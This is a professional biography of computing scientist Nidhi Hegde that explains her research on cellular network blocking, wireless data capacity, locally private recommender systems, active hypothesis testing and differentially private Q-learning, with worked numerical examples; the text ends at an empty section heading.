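# Nidhi Hegde: a professional biography, from networking research to the University of Alberta and Amii

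## Education, doctoral research and first posts, to 2004

Nidhi Hegde is an associate professor of computing science at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada. Hegde studies privacy, fairness and robustness in machine learning, and is also a fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of Canada's three national AI institutes, where Hegde holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The research organisation CIFAR runs these research appointments with funding from Canada's national AI strategy. Hegde trained in telecommunications and came to machine learning fairly late. Hegde spent most of the two decades after the doctorate in industrial research, at first studying how many calls a mobile phone network can carry before it starts turning callers away.

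Two other researchers publish under the name Nidhi Hegde, one at IIT Kanpur in India and one at Google Research. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the Alberta researcher as *Nidhi Hegde 0001*, with papers from 2000 onward.

| Date | Degree or post | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | BSc with specialization in biochemistry, University of Alberta | Documented |
| 1997 | MSc in computer science, University of Missouri-Kansas City | Documented |
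| 2000 | PhD in telecommunications and computer networking, University of Missouri-Kansas City | Documented |
| By March 2001 | Lucent Technologies, role unknown | Inferred from an e-mail address |
| About 2002 to 2003 | Inria Sophia Antipolis, France, role unknown | Inferred from publications |
| By November 2003, probably through 2004 | CWI, Amsterdam, role unknown | Affiliation documented, length of stay inferred |
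| January 2005 to about 2014 | France Telecom R&D, then Technicolor | Start documented, later dates approximate |
| About 2015 to early 2020 | Nokia Bell Labs, then Borealis AI | Approximate |
| Since 2020 | University of Alberta and Amii | Affiliation documented, start year approximate |

Hegde's first degree was in biochemistry, from the University of Alberta, where Hegde now works. The title and supervisor of the doctoral thesis are harder to establish, because the thesis appears neither in dblp nor in the early years of the publication list kept by Hegde's lab at Alberta. Khosrow Sohraby, of the same department in Kansas City, is the obvious candidate for supervisor because he co-wrote Hegde's first two conference papers, but co-authorship doesn't prove that he supervised the thesis.

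### Blocking probability and differential privacy

Two technical ideas run through the career, one from each half of it.

Blocking probability is the chance that a network refuses a new call because every circuit in the cell is busy. A cell is the area that one base station serves, and a circuit is whatever a call needs to itself for as long as it lasts, such as a radio frequency or a time slot. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang found the standard formula in 1917. It assumes that calls arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, and that a refused caller gives up. Write *a* for the load, meaning the arrival rate multiplied by the average length of a call, and *c* for the number of circuits. Then the blocking probability is

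B = (a^c / c!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^c / c!)

If one call arrives per minute and calls last two minutes on average, the load is 2. For a cell with 3 circuits, the relative weights of finding 0, 1, 2 or 3 circuits busy are then 1, 2, 2 and 4/3, which add up to 19/3. All three circuits are therefore busy 4/19 of the time, and the cell turns away about 21% of calls, even though it has one circuit more than the average demand. A fourth circuit would reduce that to just under 10%.

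A cell that is busy 21% of the time refuses 21% of calls only if calls are as likely to arrive when it is full as at any other time. This is true when calls arrive independently, but in real traffic they often don't.

Differential privacy is much younger (computer scientists formulated it in 2006), and the first title on privacy in dblp's list of Hegde's papers dates from 2012. It is a guarantee about a randomised procedure M that takes in a dataset and puts out an answer. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible answers. M is ε-differentially private if

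Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

Adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is. At ε = 0 the output can't depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless. The probabilities can differ by about 10% at ε = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and at ε = 10, where there is hardly any guarantee, by a factor of about 22,000.

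The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have some disease. One person can change the count by at most 1, and noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε, is enough to hide that change. The published count is off by 1 on average when ε = 1, and by 10 when ε = 0.1. A designer gives up accuracy to get more privacy, much as a network operator adds circuits to lower the blocking probability.

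### Soft handoff and bursty traffic

Erlang's formula describes callers who stay in one place. When a caller moves between cells, the network has to hand the call over from one base station to the next. Older systems broke the first connection before making the second. In a soft handoff, the phone stays connected to two or more base stations at once during the move. It can use whichever link is better at the time, so the operator needs less spare signal strength to guard against fading, but the call takes up a channel in each cell involved.

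Hegde and Sohraby presented a mathematical model of this at SIGMETRICS 2000, a leading conference on measuring and modelling the performance of computer systems. In the journal version, *On the impact of soft handoff in cellular systems* (2002), they called the period in which one phone occupies several channels "freeze time". They examined blocked new calls, blocked handoffs, and the chance that the network drops a call partway through. They found that freeze time can have a major effect on performance unless callers hardly move.

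A rough calculation makes this plausible. Say that a phone changes cells once a minute and holds both channels for six seconds each time. On average it then occupies 1.1 channels. If every caller in the 3-circuit cell behaves this way, the load goes from 2 to 2.2, and blocking from 21% to 24%. Double the speed of the callers and the extra load doubles too. (This treats the double occupancy simply as extra traffic. The published model follows the handoffs themselves.)

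The exact version of such a model quickly becomes very large, because the state of each cell depends on the calls its neighbours pass to it. Ten cells with 20 circuits each have more than 16 trillion combinations of busy-circuit counts, even without tracking which phones are in the middle of a handoff. Hegde and Sohraby gave the exact formulation, then used several fixed-point approximations to reduce the computation. A fixed-point method generally starts with a guess at how many handoffs reach each cell, calculates the blocking one cell at a time, uses that blocking to correct the guess, and repeats until the values stop changing.

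The next paper, *Blocking in Large Mobile Cellular Networks with Bursty Traffic* (Hegde and Sohraby, 2001), dropped Erlang's assumption about arrivals. It allowed calls to be correlated in time, so that one busy minute tends to follow another, and in space, so that neighbouring cells can fill up together, as they would around a stadium or a traffic jam. Hegde and Sohraby modelled the traffic as a Markov-modulated Poisson process, in which the arrival rate jumps at random between several levels and calls arrive as Erlang supposed between jumps.

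An example shows why this breaks the formula. If the 3-circuit cell alternates between long quiet spells with no calls and equally long busy spells with a load of 4, the average load is still 2. But every call arrives in a busy spell, and Erlang's formula at a load of 4 gives a refusal rate of 45%. An engineer who measured only the average load would expect 21%.

In that example the spells are long enough to treat one at a time. In general they aren't, and Hegde and Sohraby showed that the exact problem is mathematically intractable even for a single cell. They therefore assumed that each cell has infinitely many circuits. No call is then refused or affects another, so the calculation can be split into manageable parts. For any one history of the arrival rate, the number of calls in progress follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. Because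 the history is itself random, the overall result is a Poisson distribution with a random mean, or mixed Poisson. For steady traffic, the assumption introduces no error once the distribution is cut off at the actual number of circuits and rescaled. With a mean of 2 and 3 circuits, the probability of a full cell is again 4/19.

For correlated traffic, Hegde and Sohraby found a recursion for the joint moments of the number of busy circuits in different cells, which include the averages, variances, covariances and higher-order moments. They could determine blocking accurately from these moments. They also proposed approximating the true distribution of busy circuits with a simple mixed-Poisson distribution, which fitted the exact finite model very well in their numerical tests. With only a few moments, its accuracy depended on the average load and the burstiness of the traffic, but it stayed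 close within what they considered a reasonable range of burstiness.

Burstiness had a major impact on performance in those tests. More surprisingly, in certain cases with infinitely many circuits in each cell, it made no difference whether callers moved. But with unlimited circuits a handoff can never fail, and failed handoffs are a large part of why movement causes problems in a real network. So the result doesn't contradict the soft handoff paper, where channels are scarce and moving callers use more of them.

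### Lucent, Inria and CWI

Most of the evidence for where Hegde worked between the doctorate in 2000 and the start at France Telecom in January 2005 comes from author affiliations and similar details in papers.

The first trace of Hegde at Lucent Technologies, the American telecoms company that then owned Bell Labs, is an e-mail address on the SIGMETRICS 2001 page for the bursty-traffic paper, which was last updated in March of that year. The affiliation printed under both authors' names is still the University of Missouri-Kansas City, so Hegde most likely did the work as a student and had since moved to Lucent. The address doesn't show whether the job was permanent or when it began.

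Bell Labs, now part of Nokia, also includes the 2002 soft handoff article in its online list of publications. Hegde and Sohraby were the only authors, so the listing is consistent with one of them having a Bell Labs connection, and the e-mail address suggests it was Hegde. But such listings are weak evidence, because Bell Labs also lists *Wireless Data Performance in Multi-Cell Scenarios* (2004), on which Hegde's affiliation was CWI and another author, Sem Borst, had the Bell Labs affiliation.

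Hegde also wrote papers with Dan Avidor and Sayandev Mukherjee of Bell Labs on how an operator should set up soft handoff in UMTS, the third-generation mobile standard. The first, *Impact of soft handoff threshold and maximum active group size …* (2003), examines the maximum number of base stations that may serve a phone at once and the threshold for joining that group. A base station may join only if its signal loses not much more strength on the way to the phone than the best station's signal does. The three researchers worked out how these two settings affect the chance of an outage and how much power the base stations must transmit per phone to keep outages down to a given level. In this analysis, soft handoff uses up power as well as channels. The three published further papers in 2004 and 2006, by which time Hegde was in Europe, so the dates of those papers don't show when Hegde left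 Lucent.

The evidence that Hegde spent time at Inria, France's national research institute for computing, is thinner. The conference record for Hegde and Altman (2003), *Capacity of multiservice WCDMA networks with variable GoS*, lists only one institution for the two authors, Inria's Sophia Antipolis centre. Eitan Altman had worked there since 1990, so the listing may refer only to him. A 2002 paper with Konstantin Avrachenkov, another Inria researcher, on guaranteeing different levels of service to internet traffic makes a stay at Sophia Antipolis more plausible. Neither paper shows what the position was or whether Inria paid for it.

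Hegde's paper with Altman shows her research moving from calls to data. A voice call needs a fixed rate, so a full cell has to refuse it. A download can slow down instead, so blocking is the wrong measure of how well the network serves it. Hegde and Altman proposed a "delay aware capacity", the highest rate at which downloads can arrive while their expected delay stays under a chosen limit. They computed this capacity and the blocking probability of real-time calls for a network of several cells in which both kinds of traffic share the radio channel.

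CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam, is the best documented of the three. *Wireless Data Performance in Multi-Cell Scenarios* (Bonald, Borst and colleagues, 2003), a CWI report dated 14 November 2003, lists CWI as Hegde's only affiliation. According to the report, Borst and Hegde did part of the work under a CWI project called "Wireless Networks", with a grant from France Telecom R&D. CWI's annual report for 2004 describes the project as developing queueing models and algorithms for planning and running wireless networks that carry several kinds of traffic. This is good evidence that Hegde worked at CWI in late 2003, but it does not establish the job title or the start and end dates.

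The report addressed interference between neighbouring base stations, which earlier studies of a single station had left out. Within one cell, downloads share the channel equally, and the average transfer time is σ / ((1 − ρ)C), where σ is the average file size, C is the rate a user would get alone and ρ is the load, the fraction of the cell's capacity in demand. A one-megabit file on a one-megabit-per-second channel takes 2 seconds at half load and 10 seconds at 90% load. When a neighbouring station transmits, C drops and downloads take longer, so the cell itself transmits for longer, which slows the neighbour's downloads. Even with two cells and one class of user, the resulting model is barely possible to solve exactly.

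Bonald and colleagues therefore looked for bounds. The crude bounds assume that all the neighbours are always silent, or always transmitting. If interference halves C, for example, and so raises the load from 0.4 to 0.8, the average number of downloads in progress, ρ/(1 − ρ), lies somewhere between 0.67 and 4. The sharper bounds let the neighbours switch on and off, but calculate each neighbour's activity as if its own surroundings never changed. These bounds have no general formula, so the researchers solved two extreme cases, in which the neighbours switch either very fast or very slowly. In both cases, the result depends only on the loads, not on details such as the spread of file sizes. In their numerical experiments, the upper bounds from the slow case were conservative and extremely close to the true values. SIGMETRICS accepted the paper for its 2004 edition, with an acceptance rate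 of 12.4% according to the lab's list at the University of Alberta.

The length of Hegde's stay in Amsterdam can only be inferred. CWI's records include *Sojourn times in finite-capacity Processor-Sharing queues* (Boxma, Hegde and Borst, 2005), which they presumably wrote in 2004 and presented in Paris in January 2005, the month Hegde started at France Telecom. The paper combines the two measures, so that a cell admits a limited number of downloads at a time and those it admits share the channel. It gives the whole distribution of transfer times for such a cell, where the simpler formula gives only the average, along with two approximations that take much less computing. However, a CWI listing is no firmer proof of employment than a Bell Labs one, since CWI also lists *Capacity of wireless data networks with intra- and inter-cell mobility* (Borst, Hegde and Proutière, 2006), from a year after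 Hegde had left for France Telecom.

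## France Telecom and Technicolor, 2005 to 2014

In January 2005 Hegde joined France Telecom R&D (later Orange Labs), which had helped fund the Amsterdam work on interference. Most of the papers dblp lists from the next five years are still about network problems, such as how many voice calls a Wi-Fi network can carry. Hegde wrote several of them with Sem Borst and Alexandre Proutière, who had also worked on the interference problem.

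### Why moving users can raise capacity

In her doctoral work, Hegde treated users' movement as a drain on network capacity, because a phone passing between two cells takes up a channel in both. But in 2006, Borst, Proutière and Hegde found that for downloads, movement tends to increase the amount of data a network can carry. *Flow-level performance and capacity of wireless networks with user mobility* (Bonald, Borst and colleagues, 2009), a survey Hegde wrote with four co-authors, explains the model and the result.

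The model divides the network into zones. Each zone belongs to one cell and has a fixed data rate, which a phone there gets when the base station is serving no other phone. Phones move between zones at random, and the long-run share of time each spends in each zone is known. Downloads start at random times, have random sizes and leave the system when complete. Capacity is the heaviest traffic the network can carry before the backlog of unfinished downloads grows without limit.

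A cell might have a good zone, where the rate is 4 megabits per second, and a bad zone, where it is 1. If half of all downloads start in each zone and nobody moves, a megabit takes 0.25 seconds to send in the good zone and 1 second in the bad zone, or 0.625 seconds on average. The cell can therefore carry 1.6 megabits per second, the harmonic mean of the two rates. Downloads in the bad zone take four times as long to send, so a busy base station spends 80% of its time on them.

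If the phones move about and spend half their time in each zone, downloads in a cell close to overload last long enough for every phone to visit both zones many times. About half the phones are in the good zone at any moment, so a base station that gives every phone equal time sends at 4 megabits per second half the time and at 1 the other half. Its capacity rises to 2.5 megabits per second, the ordinary average, because no phone has to download a whole file over a bad connection.

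The size of the gain depends on how the base station shares its time. The researchers studied a standard family of sharing rules with a fairness setting α, which can be any positive number. Their formula gives these capacities for the example cell when phones move:

| α | What the base station does | Capacity (megabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Gives all phones nearly equal data rates | 1.6 |
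| 1 | Gives all phones equal time | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | Favours phones in the good zone | 3.4 |
| Close to 0 | Serves almost only phones in the good zone | 4 |

Without movement, the capacity is 1.6 whichever rule the base station uses. The general result covers many cells and several groups of users who move in different ways. For every α, a network with moving users can carry any traffic it could carry if they stood still, provided that their probability of being in each place is the same in both cases. Reducing α also never lowers capacity. Bonald and colleagues refer readers to *Mobility-Driven Scheduling in Wireless Networks* (2009), by Borst, Hegde and Proutière, for the proofs.

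Giving priority to phones with a good signal normally means worse service for everyone else. If users move, though, someone at the edge of a cell may soon be near a base station, so the network can gain capacity without necessarily worsening that person's service. Scheduling the whole network purely for maximum capacity could still leave some users with almost no service. Borst and colleagues therefore stressed that movement also helps when each base station independently follows a fair sharing rule.

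The survey includes a numerical example of a road with evenly spaced base stations, cells 1 kilometre across and rates between 2 and 4 megabits per second. Without movement, the limit is 2.35 megabits per second per cell. When users moved at 90 kilometres an hour, lowering α raised both this limit and the average download speed. With α close to 0, users who moved faster got higher download speeds. The files average only 75 kilobytes, and a file of that size takes 0.2 seconds to download at 3 megabits per second. A car at 90 kilometres an hour travels 5 metres in that time, so movement can hardly matter on a quiet network until congestion makes downloads take longer.

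An operator can get a simple, conservative capacity estimate by ignoring movement. But this part of the model leaves out interference between cells and the overhead of handoffs, which Hegde had studied in the doctoral work. The proof that movement also shortens downloads covers only movement within one cell, under a narrower set of sharing rules. The evidence that movement between cells shortens them is numerical. *Opportunistic gains of mobility in cellular data networks* (2015) supports the basic effect. It finds gains from movement even under a fair rule that ignores signal quality, and backs up its mathematical analysis with system-level simulations.

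At Orange Labs, Hegde also worked with Fabien Mathieu and Diego Perino on peer-to-peer live streaming, in which viewers pass pieces of a broadcast to one another instead of all fetching them from a central server. Their papers include *Size Does Matter (in P2P Live Streaming)* (2009).

### The move to Technicolor

Hegde mentions "a few years" at the Paris research lab of Technicolor, the film and media technology company, on a web page titled *Nidhi Hegde*, but gives no dates. Affiliations listed elsewhere narrow the dates somewhat. The 2009 survey still lists Hegde at Orange Labs, as does the committee list for WiOpt 2010, a wireless networks conference that Hegde co-chaired as a programme chair. The conference opened on 31 May 2010, according to dblp's *8th WiOpt 2010* (2010), though organisers usually draw up such lists months ahead.

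Hegde's first papers with Laurent Massoulié date from 2012. Massoulié worked at Technicolor from 2006 to 2012, according to the Collège de France's *Laurent Massoulié*, so Hegde probably joined the lab between 2010 and 2012. Hegde's time there ended by January 2015, when Hegde started at Bell Labs.

Hegde worked on a much wider range of problems at Technicolor. In *Optimal control of end-user energy storage* (2012), she and three colleagues studied when a household with a battery should buy and store electricity as prices change. *Self-Organizing Flows in Social Networks* (2012), written with Massoulié and Laurent Viennot, is about whether people with limited attention get content that interests them when they choose their own contacts.

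### A recommender that nobody has to trust

The Technicolor paper that matters most for Hegde's later career is about privacy. In *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines*, Banerjee, Hegde and Massoulié (2012) asked whether a recommender system can be accurate if its users don't trust it with their data. They had good reason to ask, because Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had already shown that people could be identified in the supposedly anonymous film ratings that Netflix released for a prize competition.

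In the centralised version of differential privacy, a trusted company collects the true ratings and adds noise only to what it publishes. Banerjee and colleagues used the stronger version, local differential privacy, in which each person's data is randomised before the collector receives it, so people don't have to trust the collector. A leak or a dishonest employee can expose only the randomised data.

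The simplest way to do this is randomised response, which predates differential privacy. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys in which people might be reluctant to answer truthfully. For a yes-or-no question and a privacy setting ε, each person gives the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise.

As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 users say whether they liked a film, with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Each answers truthfully with probability 3/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone who liked the film as from someone who didn't, and three is exactly the factor e^ε that the guarantee allows. Nobody can be sure what any one user thought, but the total is still informative. If the true share who liked the film is p, the expected share of "yes" reports is

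¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + ½p

So 600 "yes" reports imply that p is about 70%.

That estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 honest answers. A 10-point change in the true share changes the reported share by only 5 points, so correcting for the noise doubles the random error. The standard error is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for honest answers. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of users, so it takes about 4,600 noisy answers to match the precision of 1,000 honest ones. With ε = 0.1, people tell the truth only 52.5% of the time, and it takes nearly 480,000 noisy answers.

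### How many users it takes to sort the films

Recommending films requires more than knowing how popular each one is. In the model of Banerjee and colleagues, N items, such as films, belong to a small number of hidden groups. Users also belong to hidden groups, and the chance that a user likes a film depends only on their two groups. Each user has rated w films, picked at random. The system has to work out the films' groups from privatised answers and publish them, so that people can find their own recommendations at home by comparing the groups with what they have already seen. The "price of privacy" is the number of users needed to work out the groups in this way.

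Banerjee and colleagues first proved a lower bound on the number of users that any method needs. With two groups, there are 2^N ways to sort the N films, so finding the right one takes N bits. An answer that satisfies local differential privacy can carry at most about 1.44ε bits about the user's data, so the number of users must be at least on the order of N/ε.

This minimum is nearly achievable when each user has rated a fixed fraction of all films. The system picks two films at random for each user, who reports through randomised response whether they rated the two alike. It then adds up the answers for each pair and uses spectral clustering to group films that people tend to rate alike. For a fixed ε, this takes on the order of N log N users, a logarithmic factor above the minimum.

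But most people have seen only a tiny fraction of the films in a large catalogue. With 10,000 films and 10 ratings per user, the chance that a given user has rated both films in a random pair is about one in a million, so almost every answer is pure noise.

The researchers proved that part of this difficulty is unavoidable, and used a small example without any privacy to show why. Suppose there are 1,000 films and each user knows the group of just one, picked at random. If users can report everything they know, covering all the films takes about 7,500 users on average. Now suppose each user can send only one bit, in answer to a yes-or-no question. The question has to be written without knowing which film the user knows about, so it might be "Is your film number 17, and is it in group A?" One user in 2,000 says yes, and the system needs about 1,000 such answers, or 2 million users. Even with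 better questions, the number of users needed grows with the square of the number of films.

Local differential privacy has a similar effect, because it hides which films people have rated as well as their ratings. Banerjee and colleagues showed that when users have few ratings, an answer carries much less than 1.44ε bits about the groups, because the question is mostly about films the user knows nothing about. If w is small enough, each answer carries at most on the order of w/N bits, so collecting N bits takes on the order of N²/w users. If only the ratings need to be private, the system can ask users about pairs of films they have rated, and N log N users are enough again.

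For a fixed ε, and leaving out constant factors, the results are:

| Films rated by each user (w) | Minimum number of users | Number that is enough for the researchers' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed fraction of N | N | N log N |
| A vanishing fraction of N | N²/w² | (N² log N)/w |
| Much fewer than the cube root of N | N²/w | (N² log N)/w |

With 10,000 films and 10 ratings per user, N²/w is 10 million, a thousand times the basic minimum of 10,000. These figures show how the minimums grow, but they aren't forecasts for a real service because the constants could be large. The N²/w minimum assumes that ε is below ln 2 (about 0.69), so it doesn't apply to the earlier illustration, which used ln 3.

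MaxSense, the algorithm for users with few ratings, gives each user a long random list of films and asks whether they liked any of them. Films they haven't rated count as not liked. If a user has rated 10 of 10,000 films, a list of about 1,000 will contain one of those 10 on average, so the true answer usually has a reasonable chance of being either yes or no. The user replies through randomised response. Each film's score is the number of "yes" replies from users whose list included it, and the system puts films with similar scores in the same group.

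A "yes" says very little about any particular film on a list of 1,000, which is why the method needs so many users. The randomisation adds to this. The number of users MaxSense needs is proportional to 1/ε̂², where

ε̂ = 2(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

This is 1 at ε = ln 3 and about 0.1 at ε = 0.1, so the stricter setting requires about 100 times as many users, similar to the increase for the single film. When ε is above 1, a variant in which each user answers several questions makes better use of the privacy allowance, and the number of users required falls in proportion to 1/ε instead.

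MaxSense can fail to distinguish films that appeal to different users, which matters for a recommender. It gives each film a single score, which depends on how often users like it. Suppose half of all users like only thrillers, the other half like only musicals, and there are as many thrillers as musicals. Both kinds of film then get the same expected score, and the algorithm can't tell them apart however many users take part. The guarantee excludes such cases by requiring different groups of films to have different expected scores. Banerjee and colleagues left open the problem of doing as well under a weaker condition.

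The N²/w minimum applies only when the system can't choose each question based on earlier answers. For systems that can, they proved a minimum of the order of N log N in the case where each user has rated one film, so a much better method than MaxSense might still exist. A journal version followed in 2015 under a slightly different title, *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommender Systems*.

Differential privacy later became a main theme of Hegde's work on learning algorithms. According to Amii's *Meet Nidhi Hegde* (2024), Hegde first became interested in it when working with a company on a recommender system for films. This may have been the Technicolor project, since Hegde lists privacy in recommendations among the topics there and the 2012 paper uses films as its example, but Amii doesn't name the company or give a date.

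## Nokia Bell Labs and Borealis AI, 2015 to early 2020

In January 2015 Hegde joined Bell Labs in France, then part of the telecoms company Alcatel-Lucent. That company was formed in 2006, when the French firm Alcatel merged with Lucent, where Hegde had probably worked around 2001. Nokia took over Alcatel-Lucent during Hegde's time there. *Olivier Delaby*, Nokia's biography of another Bell Labs researcher, gives 2016 as the year he moved from Alcatel to Nokia.

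Hegde stayed until March 2018 and led a new team on mathematics and algorithms for machine learning in networks and systems, according to a biography by Hegde. Hegde doesn't name the other members, so published papers are the best evidence of the work. Some of it was still about networks. dblp lists papers from 2018 and 2019 with Arpan Mukhopadhyay and Marc Lelarge on how large caching systems should copy content and match requests to the copies. But in 2017 Hegde also had a paper at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences.

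### Choosing the next question

In *Adaptive Active Hypothesis Testing under Limited Information* (2017), Cecchi and Hegde studied how to find the true answer among many possibilities, using as few unreliable tests as possible. Medical diagnosis and sending a customer's question to the right expert are both problems of this kind. Their main example is a service that pays people to label things such as images. The possible labels are the possible answers, and asking a worker is a test.

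Each worker covers a group of labels and answers only whether the right label is in that group. The system is given the group and a minimum accuracy p above 1/2, but not the worker's true accuracy, which may be higher and may depend on the label. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that the exact probability of every response was known.

The system starts by treating all labels as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every label that fits the answer by p and the probability of every other label by 1 − p, then rescales them to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with the minimum accuracy in place of the true one. Suppose there are 32 labels, and a worker with p = 0.75 who covers half of them says yes. Each of those 16 labels goes from 3.1% to 4.7%, and the others drop to 1.6%. The system stops when one label's probability exceeds 1 − δ, where δ is a small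 number the designer chooses.

Ideally, the system would always ask the question that raises the probability of the right label most, but it doesn't know which label that is. Cecchi and Hegde derived a lower bound on the expected rise. The unknown part of this bound is the same for every worker, so the system can ignore it and compare workers by the score

d²v² ÷ (1 − d²(1 − 2v)²)

Here d = 2p − 1, and v is the smaller of two totals, the probability of the labels in the worker's group and the probability of those outside it. The score is high for accurate workers whose group splits the remaining probability evenly.

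With 32 equally likely labels, a generalist who covers half of them with p = 0.75 scores 0.0625. A specialist who recognises only one label, with p = 0.8, scores about 0.0005, so the system starts with generalists. Once a single label reaches a probability of 50%, the specialist in that label scores 0.09. The generalist still can't score more than 0.0625, so the system switches to the specialist.

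Cecchi and Hegde proved that any system that updates its probabilities this way needs, on average, a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to log(1/δ), and that their method needs no more than that, up to a constant factor. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% therefore roughly doubles the main part of the number of questions. The lower bound doesn't rule out a better updating rule.

In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2017), one reviewer objected that the bounds depend only on δ and leave out the number of labels and workers. This is a real gap, because even with perfect answers, picking the right label out of 32 takes five yes-or-no questions, and picking it out of 1,000 takes about ten. The same reviewer found the example unnatural, and wondered why the workers don't just name the label and how anyone would know their accuracy.

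In simulations with 100 labels, 15 workers and δ at about 0.001, the method never chose the wrong label in 1,000 runs of each setting. It still performed well when the system moderately understated accuracies of 85 to 90%, so a cautious guess at accuracy may be good enough.

Cecchi and Hegde also compared their method with the standard one, which the statistician Herman Chernoff published in 1959. Chernoff's method chooses the worker who best distinguishes the two most likely labels. In one test, all the workers were specialists, and the specialist in the correct label was slightly less accurate than the others (65% against 70%). Chernoff's method never chose that specialist, whose answers would have been very informative, and it needed more questions than the new method. The system was given the workers' true accuracies in this test, so the new method's advantage came from its choice of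 questions rather than from how it handled limited knowledge of the workers.

The paper resembles Hegde's earlier work despite its different subject. Matching tasks to workers, like sharing a radio channel among phones, means allocating scarce resources. Hegde and two colleagues had also tried to recover hidden information from noisy one-bit answers in their 2012 work on private recommendations, and had compared an algorithm with the minimum that any method needs. In that work the noise was deliberate and the algorithm didn't use earlier answers to choose later questions, whereas choosing the next question became the main problem at Bell Labs.

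### Editorial and conference roles

Hegde kept close ties to research on network performance while moving into machine learning. A list of service roles by Hegde includes the following:

| Role | Years |
|---|---|
| Editor, *ACM SIGMETRICS Performance Evaluation Review* | 2015 to 2019 |
| Editor, *IEEE/ACM Transactions on Networking* | From 2016 |
| Programme co-chair, joint SIGMETRICS / IFIP Performance conference, with Alexandre Proutière | 2016 |
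| Editor, *Performance Evaluation* | From 2019 |
| Programme co-chair, IFIP Performance conference, with Jim Dai and Peter Harrison | 2020 |

Hegde's own page and Amii's profile both list the *Transactions on Networking* and *Performance Evaluation* roles as current, but neither is dated, so it isn't certain that Hegde still holds them. Hegde introduced a series on diversity at *Performance Evaluation Review* in 2018.

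### Borealis AI

Hegde next worked at Borealis AI, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute. Davidson (2021), in an article for CIFAR, says Hegde started there in 2018. The Bell Labs job ended in March of that year, but the month Hegde started at Borealis AI is unclear. Hegde stayed until early 2020 and started at the University of Alberta that February.

Hegde was a research team lead. In a university profile, Hegde describes the team's work as privacy-preserving methods for machine learning models, along with other applications for the bank. The little public information on those applications includes a Canadian patent application from the bank, *System and Method for Machine Learning Architecture with Privacy-Preserving Node Embeddings*, which lists Gaurav Sharma, Hegde and Facundo Sapienza as the inventors. A node embedding represents one member of a network, such as an account in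 a payment network, as a list of numbers that a model can use.

In an interview with the University of Alberta (2020), Hegde said that more than 17 years in industry research had provided "a practical perspective to work on real problems".

### What a value function gives away

Hegde's best-documented work at Borealis AI is about privacy in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step, the program observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. A program that recommends music might receive a reward whenever a listener presses the thumbs-up button.

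Q-learning is a common way to do this. The program learns a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. After each step it makes the correction

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate η sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose γ = 0.9, the reward is 1 and the best value in the next state is 6. The estimate then moves towards 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. With η = 0.5, an estimate of 5 rises to 5.7.

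Once the values have settled, anyone who has the value function and knows which state comes next can work backwards to the reward. Here, it is 6.4 − 0.9 × 6 = 1. If the rewards came from people's reactions, releasing the value function could therefore reveal their preferences. Even someone who sees only the program's behaviour can try to work out the rewards, using methods called inverse reinforcement learning.

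### Noise in the shape of a function

In *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous State Spaces*, Wang and Hegde (2019) sought to protect the rewards with differential privacy, which limits how much a small change in the input can affect the probability of any output. The usual approach of adding separate noise to the value of each state fails when states vary continuously, as a patient's temperature does, because there are infinitely many of them.

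To see why, suppose two slightly different reward functions lead to values that differ by 0.1 in every state. The standard method for this kind of noise scales it to the square root of the sum of the squared differences. That is 1 for 100 states and 10 for 10,000, so the noise in each state has to be ten times as large with 10,000 states. As the number of states increases, the noise grows without limit and hides the values.

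Wang and Hegde instead added a random function, drawn from a Gaussian process, whose values at nearby states are similar. If it adds 0.3 to the value of one state, it adds almost the same to a nearly identical state. Looking up thousands of neighbouring values therefore doesn't average the noise away. In an article about the work, RBC Borealis explains that the noise depends on the Mahalanobis distance between value functions. This distance accounts for how the noise varies from state to state, so a smooth difference that the noise could easily have produced adds little to it. The distance can then stay finite however many states someone looks up, provided the learned function doesn't change too sharply.

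The algorithm adds noise repeatedly during training, and the proof has to account for the privacy lost at every round. For a fixed guarantee, the noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds need about twice as much noise. The guarantee differs from the standard form in two ways. It compares two reward functions that differ by at most 1 everywhere, rather than two datasets, and it adds a small term δ to the limit. This δ (unrelated to the one in the hypothesis-testing paper) allows for cases where the limit set by the factor e^ε alone doesn't hold. Part of it covers the chance that the random function takes unusually large values.

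This protects the rewards but not the states a person passed through or the actions taken. That matters for a medical system, where the states may contain the patient's symptoms. The guarantee also applies to an individual only if that person's data can't change the reward function by more than 1. NeurIPS's meta-review of the paper (2019) included praise for the analysis and a request for a clearer comparison with earlier work, some of which also covered changes in states and actions.

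Wang and Hegde's privacy guarantee covers continuous states, but they proved that the algorithm comes close to the best possible values only for discrete states. For continuous states, the evidence that it learns well is experimental. They tested it at ε = 0.9 and at the stricter ε = 0.45, over 100 episodes of training, and reported an improvement over existing private methods. They presented the results as learning curves without giving figures for the rewards earned, so the improvement is hard to quantify.

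### Later tests and other guarantees

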